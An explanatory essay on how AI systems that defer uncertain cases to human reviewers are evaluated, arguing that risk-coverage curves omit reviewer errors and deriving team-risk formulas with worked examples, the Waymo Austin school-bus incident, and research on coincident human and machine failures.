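# Team-level risk when AI systems defer their hardest cases to humans

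## How a model hands cases to people, and what its error curve leaves out

In many AI systems, the model answers only the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person, whose answer becomes the system's answer. Researchers call this deferral, and they have studied it for tasks as different as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting hate speech. They usually report such a system's performance as a curve of the model's error rate on the cases it keeps. The curve leaves out the cases that went to people, so it can be a poor guide to how many mistakes the model and its reviewers make in total.

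In a recent example, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was coming the other way and stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an early account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next. The car sent a prompt to remote assistance, the off-site staff who supply driverless cars with information on request. The prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and it was daylight with clear, dry weather. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of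 them before the Waymo car moved.

On this account, the car stopped and sent a question, which is roughly what its designers would want in a doubtful case, and the person gave the wrong answer. The investigation may overturn that reading. The NTSB labels its findings preliminary and subject to change, and in March 2026 it was still determining the probable cause. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, a detailed report would take one to two years.

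One incident can't give an error rate either. Calculating one takes both the number of questions the agents got wrong and the total they answered, and companies don't disclose the total. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Counting the other school buses that Waymo cars have passed doesn't help, because the count may mix software errors with human ones in unknown proportions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a software defect that, without any human error, would make cars that had stopped for a bus set off again before its lights went out. Waymo said it had fixed every affected car by November 2025, but most of the incidents came after that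 date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out why.

### Keeping, deferring and drawing the curve

In the simplest set-up, a model returns an answer and a confidence score for each case. The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The operator picks a threshold, and the model's answer is used if the score is at or above it. Otherwise, the case goes to a human reviewer, whose answer replaces the model's.

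*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons a model may be unreliable on a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, perhaps because the input lacks a relevant fact or because the model is too simple for the pattern. More training data will not necessarily fix this. A case is novel when it looks unlike anything in the training data, as when a sensor breaks. If the input lacks a relevant fact, a human reviewer who looks at the same input will lack it too, but the reviewer may find a novel case easy.

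The share of all cases that the model keeps is its coverage, $c$. The deferred share is $d = 1 - c$. Selective risk, $r(c)$, is the model's error rate on the kept cases alone:

$$r(c) = \frac{\text{model errors on kept cases}}{\text{number of kept cases}}$$

These definitions are standard. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage, as the entire performance profile of a selective classifier.

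*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) spells out how to draw it. Sort the test cases from the most confident to the least. Walk down the list, and after each case divide the errors so far by the cases so far. That gives the selective risk at that point, and the fraction of the list already covered gives the coverage. Moving the threshold up or down amounts to stopping the walk earlier or later. Here are four stops, with invented numbers for 1,000 cases:

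| Confidence threshold | Cases kept | Coverage $c$ | Model errors on kept cases | Selective risk $r(c)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12.0% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 48 | 6.0% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 60% | 18 | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% |

The curve falls from 12 percent to 1 percent as the model keeps fewer cases. A model with useless confidence scores would produce a roughly flat curve. With decent scores, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes, rejecting more cases can lower selective risk, but it also lowers coverage. Researchers often summarize the curve in a few numbers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning systems that may decline to answer, reports the area under the curve, where smaller is better, and the risk at 80 and 90 percent coverage. The model in the table would have a risk of 6.0 percent at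 80 percent coverage.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, meaning a wrong answer that the system let through. This is the number a patient would want to know if the model had classified their scan without referring it to a doctor.

### What drops out of the count

In the row with a threshold of 0.85, the model keeps 600 cases and gets 18 wrong. The error rate leaves out the other 400 cases entirely, from both the numerator and the denominator. The model would have got 102 of those wrong (120 minus 18), or about one in four, if it had decided them itself. Handing them over removes those 102 errors from the statistic, but the reviewers may still make errors on the same cases. The calculation includes nothing about the reviewers, so the curve would be the same whether the 400 cases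 were decided by a panel of specialists or by a coin toss.

The 3.0 percent error rate covers only the 600 cases the model keeps, so the whole system's rate could be lower or higher. If the reviewers got all 400 deferred cases right, the system would make 18 errors in 1,000, or 1.8 percent. The system's rate is 3.0 percent only if the reviewers also err on 3.0 percent of their cases, which means doing as well on the 400 cases the model found hardest as the model does on the 600 it found easiest. If they err more often than that, the system's error rate is higher than the curve shows.

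A falling curve doesn't necessarily mean a matching fall in the system's errors, because deferred cases aren't always solved. For one thing, reviewers can be wrong. According to the NTSB, the Austin agent was wrong about a bus with flashing lights in daylight.

The error curve is also drawn as if a reviewer were always free. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be ample when requests are rare and scattered, but far less so when many cars need help at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Once a case is deferred, the curve no longer counts it, even if it is still waiting for a reviewer.

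The least visible assumption is that reviewers are as accurate on deferred cases as on ordinary ones. A hospital may know that its radiologists read 95 percent of ordinary scans correctly. But the model handles the scans it can classify with high confidence and defers the rest, so that figure may not hold for the scans the radiologists receive. They may also read a scan differently once they know the model deferred it.

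### Deferral, advice and abstention

People often describe all of these systems as having a "human in the loop", which hides a difference in who decides. Under deferral, the human's answer counts as the system's. Under advice, the human sees the model's answer and then decides. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a judge who reads a computed risk score before ruling on bail. The errors of such a pair depend on how the person reacts to the model's answer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) cites evidence that AI systems can mislead even initially confident physicians into wrong diagnoses.

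Under abstention, the system returns no answer and nobody else decides the case. The risk-coverage curve is a much fairer summary here, because there is no second answer that could be wrong and the coverage figure shows how many cases go unanswered. The problem arises when the same curve is used for a system in which somebody does answer the remaining cases.

Waymo uses "advice" the other way round, to mean what the human gives the car, and says the car can use or reject it. In a letter to Senator Markey (2026), the company adds that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent has answered. Those requests are not deferrals, since no human answer replaced the car's, and counting them would overstate the deferred share. The Austin question does look like a deferral in practice, because the agent answered "No" and the car then moved off in line with that answer.

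Markey's office takes the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems fair, though the assurance is more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car's sensors can expose the conflict. If the agent answers a question that the car could not settle alone, the car has little to check the answer against. (Waymo does say that its cars sometimes send requests when they could confidently proceed anyway. Whether the Austin car was in that position is not public.)

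### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline a case goes back to the 1950s. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of which are hard to tell apart because of worn type and electrical noise. One of Chow's goals was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Later researchers call this ability the "reject option", and *Learning with Rejection* credits Chow with the first study of the trade-off between errors and rejections.

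Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed $\gamma$. If the model has probability $p$ of being wrong on a case, keeping the case costs $p$ on average, so the model should reject it whenever $p > \gamma$. The only thing the model needs to estimate for each case is its own chance of error, because $\gamma$ covers whatever happens after a rejection. *Learning with Rejection* mentions further medical tests and routing a caller to a customer representative as examples of such costs. But the representative can also get the call wrong, and is more likely to do so on some calls than on others, which a single fixed cost can't represent.

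Madras and colleagues changed this one term. Write $s_i = 1$ if the model passes case $i$ on and $s_i = 0$ if it keeps it, and let $\ell$ be the loss from an answer, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Learning with a reject option means making this sum small:

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(\text{model's answer}_i) + s_i\,\gamma\big]$$

Their version puts the downstream decision-maker's own loss where the fixed price stood:

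$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(\text{model's answer}_i) + s_i\,\ell(\text{human's answer}_i)\big]$$

In learning to defer, the system trains its deferral rule, often together with the model, on data about both the human's errors and the model's. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the second sum divided by the number of cases is the whole team's error rate.

They also prove how the two objectives relate. Suppose the human's loss is the same constant $\alpha$ on every case. Then the human's term is just another fixed price, and the two objectives coincide once the price of a rejection is set to match. The reject option is thus the special case in which it makes no difference which cases the human receives. A perfect reviewer, with $\alpha = 0$, fits that description, but so does a mediocre one whose mistakes fall evenly. What breaks the equivalence is unevenness, and Madras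 and colleagues argue that real decision-makers are uneven. (Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, because data on real ones were hard to obtain, so they show what follows from unevenness and not how much of it there is.)

Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Verma and Nalisnick make the same point with a self-driving car on a winding road. Under a reject option, the car hands over control when its confidence is low, whereas under learning to defer, it does so only when the human is predicted to drive better. By that standard, the Austin car's uncertainty about the bus was not enough to justify consulting an agent in Michigan without evidence that the agent was more likely to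 get it right.

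## Computing the error of the whole team

Team risk is the error rate of the whole team, which Madras and colleagues try to minimize. An operator can compute it without a trained deferral rule, using the model's coverage, its selective risk, and the reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive.

Take $N$ cases. The model keeps $cN$ of them and errs on a fraction $r(c)$, so it makes $cN \cdot r(c)$ errors. The reviewers receive the other $dN$ cases and err on a fraction $h_D$, which adds $dN \cdot h_D$ errors. Dividing the total by $N$ gives

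$$\text{team risk} = c\,r(c) + d\,h_D$$

Here $h_D$ is the human error rate on deferred cases only. An organisation is more likely to have recorded its reviewers' average error rate over all cases, which can be very different.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, call this quantity the system error. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) expresses it in terms of accuracy, as a weighted average of the expert's and the machine's. This limits what deferral can do, because on each case the team is exactly as good as whichever party answers. The paper illustrates the limit with a task in which the right label depends on two features together. Someone who saw both could always be right, but the human and the machine each use only one. Each is right half the time, and so is the team, however the system divides the cases.

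Published results sometimes give everything in the formula except $h_D$. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) is about AI agents that decide how the questions people bet on in prediction markets turned out. The agents are right on 82.93 percent of all questions. If the system settles only the questions on which the agents are unanimous and confident, it settles 47.4 percent of all questions and gets 97.87 percent of those right. The other 52.6 percent go to human arbitrators.

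The agents would have been wrong on about 31 percent of the questions they escalate. If they answered every question, they would get 17.1 percent wrong. Their errors on the questions they keep account for 1.0 percent of all questions (0.474 × 2.13), so the other 16.1 percent are in the escalated group, which makes up 52.6 percent of all questions. The team risk is 1.0 percent plus 0.526 times the arbitrators' error rate on the escalated questions. It would be 3.6 percent if the arbitrators erred on 5 percent of these questions, and 6.3 percent if they erred on 10 percent, which is about three times the error rate on the kept questions.

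### The gain over the model alone

Without reviewers, the model would make the same errors on the cases it keeps and would err on a fraction $m_D$ of the cases it now defers. Its overall error rate would be $c\,r(c) + d\,m_D$. Subtracting the team risk leaves the gain from deferral:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(m_D - h_D)$$

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove the same relation for accuracy. Deferring raises the system's accuracy by the deferred share times the average advantage of the human over the model on deferred cases. They recommend looking at the advantage separately because the overall rise also depends on the deferred share. On a hate speech dataset, for instance, the humans were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the tenth of cases that were deferred, which raises overall accuracy by only about 3 points.

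If the reviewers were perfect, $h_D$ would be zero. The gain would be $d\,m_D$, and the only errors left would be the model's own on kept cases, $c\,r(c)$. Plotting $c\,r(c)$ against coverage gives the perfect-reviewer curve. Dividing the real gain by the perfect reviewer's gives the share of the promised improvement that the team realises:

$$\frac{d\,(m_D - h_D)}{d\,m_D} = 1 - \frac{h_D}{m_D}$$

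The deferred share cancels, so the result depends on how the reviewers compare with the model on the same cases. Even if reviewers err on only 10 percent of deferred cases, the team gets just a sixth of the improvement shown by the perfect-reviewer curve if the model would have erred on 12 percent of them. If $h_D$ equals $m_D$, deferral does not reduce errors, and if $h_D$ is higher, the team makes more errors than the model would have made alone.

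The formula uses the two error rates but doesn't account for whether the errors fall on the same cases. Suppose the model would get 40 of 100 deferred cases wrong and the reviewers get 30 wrong. The reviewers may correct 10 of the model's mistakes and make no new ones, or they may correct all 40 and get 30 cases wrong that the model would have gotten right. Either way, the team makes 10 fewer errors than the model would make alone.

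### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups, with these invented error rates:

| Group | Cases | Model error | Human error | Model errors | Human errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 700 | 1% | 2% | 7 | 14 |
| Medium | 200 | 10% | 8% | 20 | 16 |
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 30% | 40 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 67 | 60 |

The human reviewers are slightly more accurate than the model overall, and more accurate on both medium and hard cases. Like the model, they are much less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. The next section explains why this pattern is common. We assume the model's confidence scores sort the groups correctly, so the hard cases go to the reviewers first, followed by the medium ones.

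If the model defers the hard group, it keeps 900 cases and gets 27 of them wrong, a selective risk of 3.0 percent. The reviewers get 30 of their 100 cases wrong. That makes 57 errors in 1,000. The model's own curve has dropped from 6.7 percent to 3.0 percent, and the team's error rate has dropped from 6.7 percent to 5.7 percent. The other options work out as follows:

| Deferred | Selective risk | Perfect-reviewer figure | Figure using the 6.0% human average | Team risk |
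| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Hard | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Medium and hard | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Everything | undefined | 0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The best of these options is to defer the medium and hard groups, which gives a team risk of 5.3 percent, slightly lower than that of the model or the humans alone. On the 300 deferred cases, the model would have made 60 errors and the reviewers make 46, so $m_D$ is 20 percent and $h_D$ is 15.3 percent. The realised share is therefore 23 percent, meaning that the team gets less than a quarter of the improvement shown on the perfect-reviewer curve.

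The fourth column replaces $h_D$ with the reviewers' average error rate over all cases, 6.0 percent. An operator who knows that reviewers aren't perfect could easily make this mistake. With both harder groups deferred, it gives a team error of $0.7 \times 1.0\% + 0.3 \times 6.0\% = 2.5\%$ and a predicted gain of 4.2 points, three times the real gain of 1.4. The average is too low for this policy because 700 of the 1,000 cases behind it are easy, and the reviewers see none of those. The fourth column is correct only in the last row, where the reviewers handle every case.

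### Where the team curve turns upward

In the table, deferring the easy group as well raises team risk from 5.3 to 6.0 percent. Nothing in the model's own curve would warn an operator about this. To see why, suppose the operator lowers coverage slightly, so that a few more cases go to reviewers. Let $m$ be the model's error rate on just those cases and $h$ the reviewers' error rate on them. Then:

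- The perfect-reviewer figure falls if $m$ is above zero.
- Selective risk falls if $m$ is above the model's average error rate on the cases it was keeping.
- Team risk falls if $m$ is above $h$.

The second condition almost always holds when the confidence scores are any good, because the model next defers the cases it is least sure of among those it still has. The condition for team risk, however, also depends on the reviewers. As coverage falls, the model begins to defer cases on which it rarely errs. Reviewers still occasionally make mistakes on such cases, so $m$ may eventually drop below $h$.

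Deferring part of the easy group can lower selective risk while raising team risk. Suppose the model's scores divide the group into two halves of 350 cases, with 6 model errors in the less certain half and 1 in the other, and the reviewers err on 7 cases in each half. The operator has already deferred the medium and hard groups and now defers the less certain half of the easy one. Selective risk falls from 1.0 percent to 0.3 percent (1 error in 350). Team risk rises from 5.3 to 5.4 percent because 7 human errors replace 6 model errors.

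The best threshold therefore lies where $m = h$, where the model and the reviewer are equally likely to err on the next case to be deferred. This point can't be found from the averages $m_D$ and $h_D$. With everything deferred, $m_D$ is 6.7 percent and $h_D$ is 6.0 percent, so deferral still beats the model alone and would look like a success in a before-and-after comparison. But the gain is 0.7 points, half of what the operator would have gained by stopping after the medium group.

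Palomba and colleagues observed this turning point in experiments. They estimated $m - h$, the human's advantage over the model, for cases right at the cutoff. On synthetic data, the human was 48.5 points more accurate on these cases at 60 percent coverage, so deferring more would have helped. At 20 percent coverage the human was 35.6 points less accurate, so the system had deferred too much. Between 40 and 50 percent coverage the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the system's accuracy peaked in the same range.

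Their real datasets gave noisier estimates at the cutoff, but the overall gains followed a similar pattern. On the hate speech data, deferring every case raised accuracy by about 1.9 points, less than the 3 points from deferring a tenth of them. On a dataset of galaxy images, where the model was generally the better classifier, deferral did harm once coverage fell below 70 percent, because the humans were then less accurate on average than the model on the cases they received. At coverages of 80 and 90 percent, the humans were an estimated 6.8 and 9.6 points more accurate than the model on those cases, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

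The condition $m = h$ gives a single best threshold only if the two error rates cross once. They may cross several times when the system ranks cases by the model's confidence alone, because human error can rise and fall along that ranking. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, avoid this problem by ranking cases by the model's expected loss minus the human's. They prove that, for any given model, the best rule defers a case when this difference exceeds a cutoff, which is zero if the number of reviews is unlimited. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state the equivalent rule for an ideal model, which is to defer when the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its best answer. They explain that a human can beat even a model that makes the best possible use of its input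 if the human knows something the input leaves out, as a doctor who has treated a patient for years might.

### When errors and reviews have different costs

So far each error has counted the same and reviews have been free. To drop both assumptions, let $\ell_M$ be the average cost of the model's errors per kept case, $\ell_H$ the average cost of the reviewers' errors per deferred case, and $k$ the cost of one review. The average cost per case is then

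$$c\,\ell_M + d\,(\ell_H + k)$$

Mozannar and colleagues allow for costs of this kind by adding optional penalties to the human's errors and to the model's.

When some errors do more harm than others, comparing error counts can give the wrong answer about whether to defer. In the hard group, the model makes 40 errors and the human reviewers make 30. If the cases are scans for a dangerous disease, a missed case might count as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. If the model's errors are 10 misses and 30 false alarms, they total 130 units, while 20 misses and 10 false alarms by the reviewers total 210. Deferring the group would then reduce the number of errors by 10 but increase the harm by 80 units.

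The cost of reviewing has a more predictable effect, making deferral worthwhile on fewer cases. If each error again costs 1 and each review costs 0.05, the model alone costs 67 per 1,000 cases. Deferring the hard group lowers the total to 62, with 57 from errors and 5 from reviews. Deferring the medium group too lowers the cost of errors to 53 but raises the cost of reviews to 15, for a total of 68. An operator who assumes reviewers are perfect would calculate a total of 32 for deferring the hard group and 22 for deferring both. The operator would therefore defer both and end up with a cost of 68, slightly worse than the 67 with no reviewers.

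Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a rule for a person who either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and solves the case from scratch. The second option has the same arithmetic as deferral. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $\beta$, and solving the case costs $\lambda$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$ and the person's with probability $a$, accepting is at least as good when

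$$p - (1-p)\,\beta \;\ge\; a - (1-a)\,\beta - \lambda$$

which simplifies to $p \ge a - \lambda/(1+\beta)$. In terms of error rates, the person should take over only if $m - h$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\beta)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the person has to be at least 25 points more accurate than the model to justify the effort. If mistakes are costlier, with $\beta = 9$, 5 points are enough.

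The rule's weak point is $a$, the person's accuracy, which Bansal and colleagues assume is the same on every case. Their main comparison sets $a$ to 1, meaning that the person is never wrong. Using a single value for $a$ repeats the mistake of plugging in the average. If $a = 0.94$ and reviews cost little, the rule hands over almost every case on which the model's confidence is below 94 percent, including any on which this person would do worse than the model.

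### Published metrics that assume a perfect reviewer

Some published figures for the whole team assume a perfect human reviewer. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposes one for online comment moderation, called Oracle-Model Collaborative Accuracy. A model ranks the comments by a review score, sends the top fraction $\alpha$ to human moderators and decides the rest. A comment counts as correct if a moderator reviewed it or if the model classified it correctly. The paper states that it makes "the simplifying assumption" that moderators are oracles, meaning that they are always right.

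They also show that the metric splits into two parts:

$$\text{OC-Acc}(\alpha) = \text{Acc} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha)$$

Acc is the model's accuracy on all comments. RE, the review efficiency, is the fraction of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. So $\alpha$ is the deferred share $d$, RE is $m_D$, and the second term is the perfect reviewer's gain, $d\,m_D$. For moderators who make mistakes, the identity becomes

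$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{Acc} + \alpha \times \big(\text{RE}(\alpha) - h_D\big)$$

When the AI defers the hard group in the 1,000-case example, the original identity gives 93.3 + 0.1 × 40 = 97.3 percent, and the corrected one gives 94.3 percent. When it also defers the medium group, the original gives 99.3 percent and the corrected one gives 94.7 percent.

The metric overstates the team's accuracy by $\alpha h_D$, which is at most $\alpha$. Kivlichan and colleagues tested review fractions from 0.1 to 20 percent, so at the low end the overstatement is at most 0.1 percentage points. But as a share of the gain the metric measures, the overstatement is $h_D/m_D$, however few comments the moderators see.

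The assumption of oracle moderators matters more when the metric is used to choose which comments moderators review. The paper uses it this way to compare sending moderators the comments most likely to be toxic with sending them the ones the model is least certain about. Sending the least certain comments did better in most comparisons, and the paper concludes that the choice of strategy affects the result much more than the choice of model. At a given review fraction, the better strategy is the one with the larger $m_D - h_D$. The oracle metric assumes $h_D$ is zero and ranks strategies by $m_D$ alone, which can reverse their order. Suppose the model errs on 40 percent of the comments selected by one strategy and moderators err on 30 percent, while the rates for another strategy are 25 and 5 percent. At a review fraction of 10 percent, the gains under the oracle metric are 4.0 points for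 the first strategy and 2.5 for the second, but the true gains are 1.0 and 2.0.

This is of some concern in moderation, because Kivlichan and colleagues list disagreement between human raters as one source of a model's uncertainty. The comments a model is uncertain about may therefore also be the ones moderators find hardest. They leave tests with real moderators to future work and warn that the difficulty of rating a comment may depend on its text in unexpected ways.

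The same curve also appears under other names. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposes a "generalized risk", the share of all cases that the model keeps and gets wrong, $c\,r(c)$. This is a sound measure of the model's undetected failures, but it equals team risk only if the reviewers make no errors. *Shifts 2.0* (2022), which introduces datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, uses error-retention curves. To draw one, researchers replace the model's predictions with the true labels, starting with the most uncertain, and plot how the error falls. Any such curve reaches zero once every case has gone to the reviewer, so the assumption that reviewers make no errors is easy to spot. In the 1,000-case example, the team's actual error at that point is 6.0 percent.

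Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, still assume that every review is correct. They study a yes-or-no classifier that sends cases with middling scores to people, and they make the assumption so that reviewer error doesn't obscure the effects of the thresholds and the review budget. If $p$ is the calibrated probability that the answer is yes, the model errs with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, and they take that as the value of reviewing the case. This value is never negative, so extra reviews can bring diminishing returns but can't do harm. They describe the extension to imperfect reviewers as straightforward, and for accuracy it only requires subtracting the reviewer's error rate on that case. At a score of 0.9, the model errs 10 percent of the time. If the reviewer errs on 15 percent of such cases, a hundred reviews add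 five errors, whereas in the original calculation they remove ten.

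## Why people and models fail on the same cases

The reviewers in the 1,000-case example err on 6.0 percent of all cases but on 30 percent of the hard ones, which are also the hardest for the model. People and models can fail on the same cases without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others for both.

### How varying difficulty makes errors coincide

Give each case $x$ two probabilities: $m(x)$, that the model gets it wrong, and $h(x)$, that a reviewer does. Suppose that the two errors are independent for any given case. Then learning that the model misread one particular scan tells you nothing new about whether the reviewer will misread it too, and the chance that both do is $m(x)\,h(x)$. Write $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ for the average error rates over all cases. Averaging the product gives

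$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \bar m\,\bar h + \operatorname{cov}(m,h)$$

The covariance is positive when the cases that are harder than average for the model tend to be harder than average for people. Dividing by $\bar m$ gives the human error rate among the cases that the model gets wrong:

$$P(\text{human wrong} \mid \text{model wrong}) = \bar h + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(m,h)}{\bar m}$$

In the example, the average of $m(x)\,h(x)$ is $0.7 \times 0.0002 + 0.2 \times 0.008 + 0.1 \times 0.12 = 0.01374$. The model and the reviewers would both be wrong on about 13.7 cases in 1,000, whereas multiplying their average error rates would give only 4.0. The covariance is 0.00972, so the reviewers' error rate on cases the model gets wrong is $0.060 + 0.00972/0.067$, or about 20.5 percent. That is more than three times their average error rate, even though the errors are independent within each case.

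The 13.7 cases also set a lower limit on team risk, because when the person and the model are both wrong, the team is wrong under any deferral rule. Even an impossibly good rule that deferred exactly the 67 cases the model gets wrong would leave an error rate of 1.4 percent.

A real rule defers by a score, and the same algebra applies to it. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the rule defers case $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

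$$h_D = \bar h + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,h)}{d}$$

Deferring the medium and hard groups gives 6.0 + 9.3 = 15.3 percent, as before. If the rule picked cases at random, the covariance would be zero and the operator could safely use the 6.0 percent average. But a confidence score is meant to pick cases with a high $m(x)$. When $h(x)$ rises with $m(x)$, a better score sends reviewers harder cases.

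This doesn't make deferral pointless, since the reviewers still do better than the model on the hard group.

### The same problem in software

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same safety-critical program in the hope that the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, that is

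$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar\theta^{\,2} + \operatorname{var}(\theta)$$

A variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a single program fails 0.58 percent of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003 percent of the time, but the actual joint failure rate is 0.37 percent, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other has about a 64 percent chance of failing too.

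John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million test cases, and decisively rejected it. Redundancy still helped in their data. According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems in which three versions voted were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, though some voting systems were worse than some single programs.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one team and easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance, as in the formula for $m$ and $h$. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller found a negative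 correlation in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They advise measuring the dependence and never assuming that failures are independent.

A person and a neural network differ more than two programming teams do, which is some reason to hope for a lower covariance. But the comparison with software is limited. In the reactor protection systems that these models describe, either program can order a shutdown, so the system fails only if both programs fail. In a deferral team, only one party decides each case, so the team fails if that party is wrong.

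### A mammogram reader with a detection tool

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to a specialist who reads breast X-rays with the help of a tool that marks features worth examining. The analysis covers only patients who have cancer, so a failure is a missed cancer.

Their parallel model follows the intended procedure, in which the reader searches the film alone and then looks at the tool's marks. A feature gets examined if either of them notices it, and the reader then judges whether it is cancer. Let $P_M$ be the tool's chance of missing the feature, $P_D$ the reader's chance of missing it, and $P_C$ the reader's chance of misjudging a feature that somebody noticed. If these failures were independent,

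$$P(\text{missed cancer}) = P_M P_D + P_C\,(1 - P_M P_D)$$

Strigini and colleagues doubted that the failures were independent. Some cancers are harder to see than others, so the product $P_M P_D$ needs a covariance added to it. Readers may also perform differently when they have the tool, so the plentiful data on unaided readers may not give the right $P_D$. They may judge a feature differently if the tool found it first. Noticing and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, which would make $P_D$ and $P_C$ hard to measure.

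The sequential model drops these assumptions. For each class of case, it uses only the tool's failure rate and the reader's failure rates after the tool has succeeded and after it has failed. The reader may react to the tool in any way. Strigini and colleagues illustrate it with invented numbers of a realistic size:

| Class | Share of cancers | Tool misses | Reader misses after tool succeeds | Reader misses after tool fails | Missed overall |
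| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 60.5% |

Overall, the pair misses 18.9 percent of cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cases to a tenth of its original value lowers the total only to 18.7 percent. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 percent, even though only a tenth of the cancers are difficult, because the reader depends on the tool in those cases.

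The mix of cases matters just as much. In a trial with 20 percent difficult cases, the same reader and tool would miss 23.5 percent of cancers. A deferral rule also changes the mix that people see, usually by much more than an increase from 10 to 20 percent difficult cases.

The gap between 40 and 90 percent looks like proof that the tool's failures lead the reader astray. Strigini and colleagues warn that it may not be, because a class can contain easier cases on which both succeed and harder ones on which both fail. The 1,000-case example shows how large such an illusion can be. Its reviewers err on 20.5 percent of the cases the model gets wrong and on 5.0 percent of those it gets right, without ever seeing the model's answers. (Seeing them can change a reviewer's accuracy too, which is a separate effect.)

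### What makes a case hard, and for whom

The size of the covariance depends on why cases are hard. Some causes affect any person or model given the same input. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing which errors clinicians share with language models, predicts that both will fail on ambiguous or atypical cases. It cites evidence from breast screening that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

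Missing information is another shared cause of failure. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents a set of Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, the clues for *advocaat* are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. Without the profession, *Rose* would also fit. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 88.8 percent of the puzzles with all three clues, 63.2 percent with two and 10.3 percent with one. Nobody has run the same test on people, but a person given only the coach and the drink would also have to choose between *advocaat* and *Rose*.

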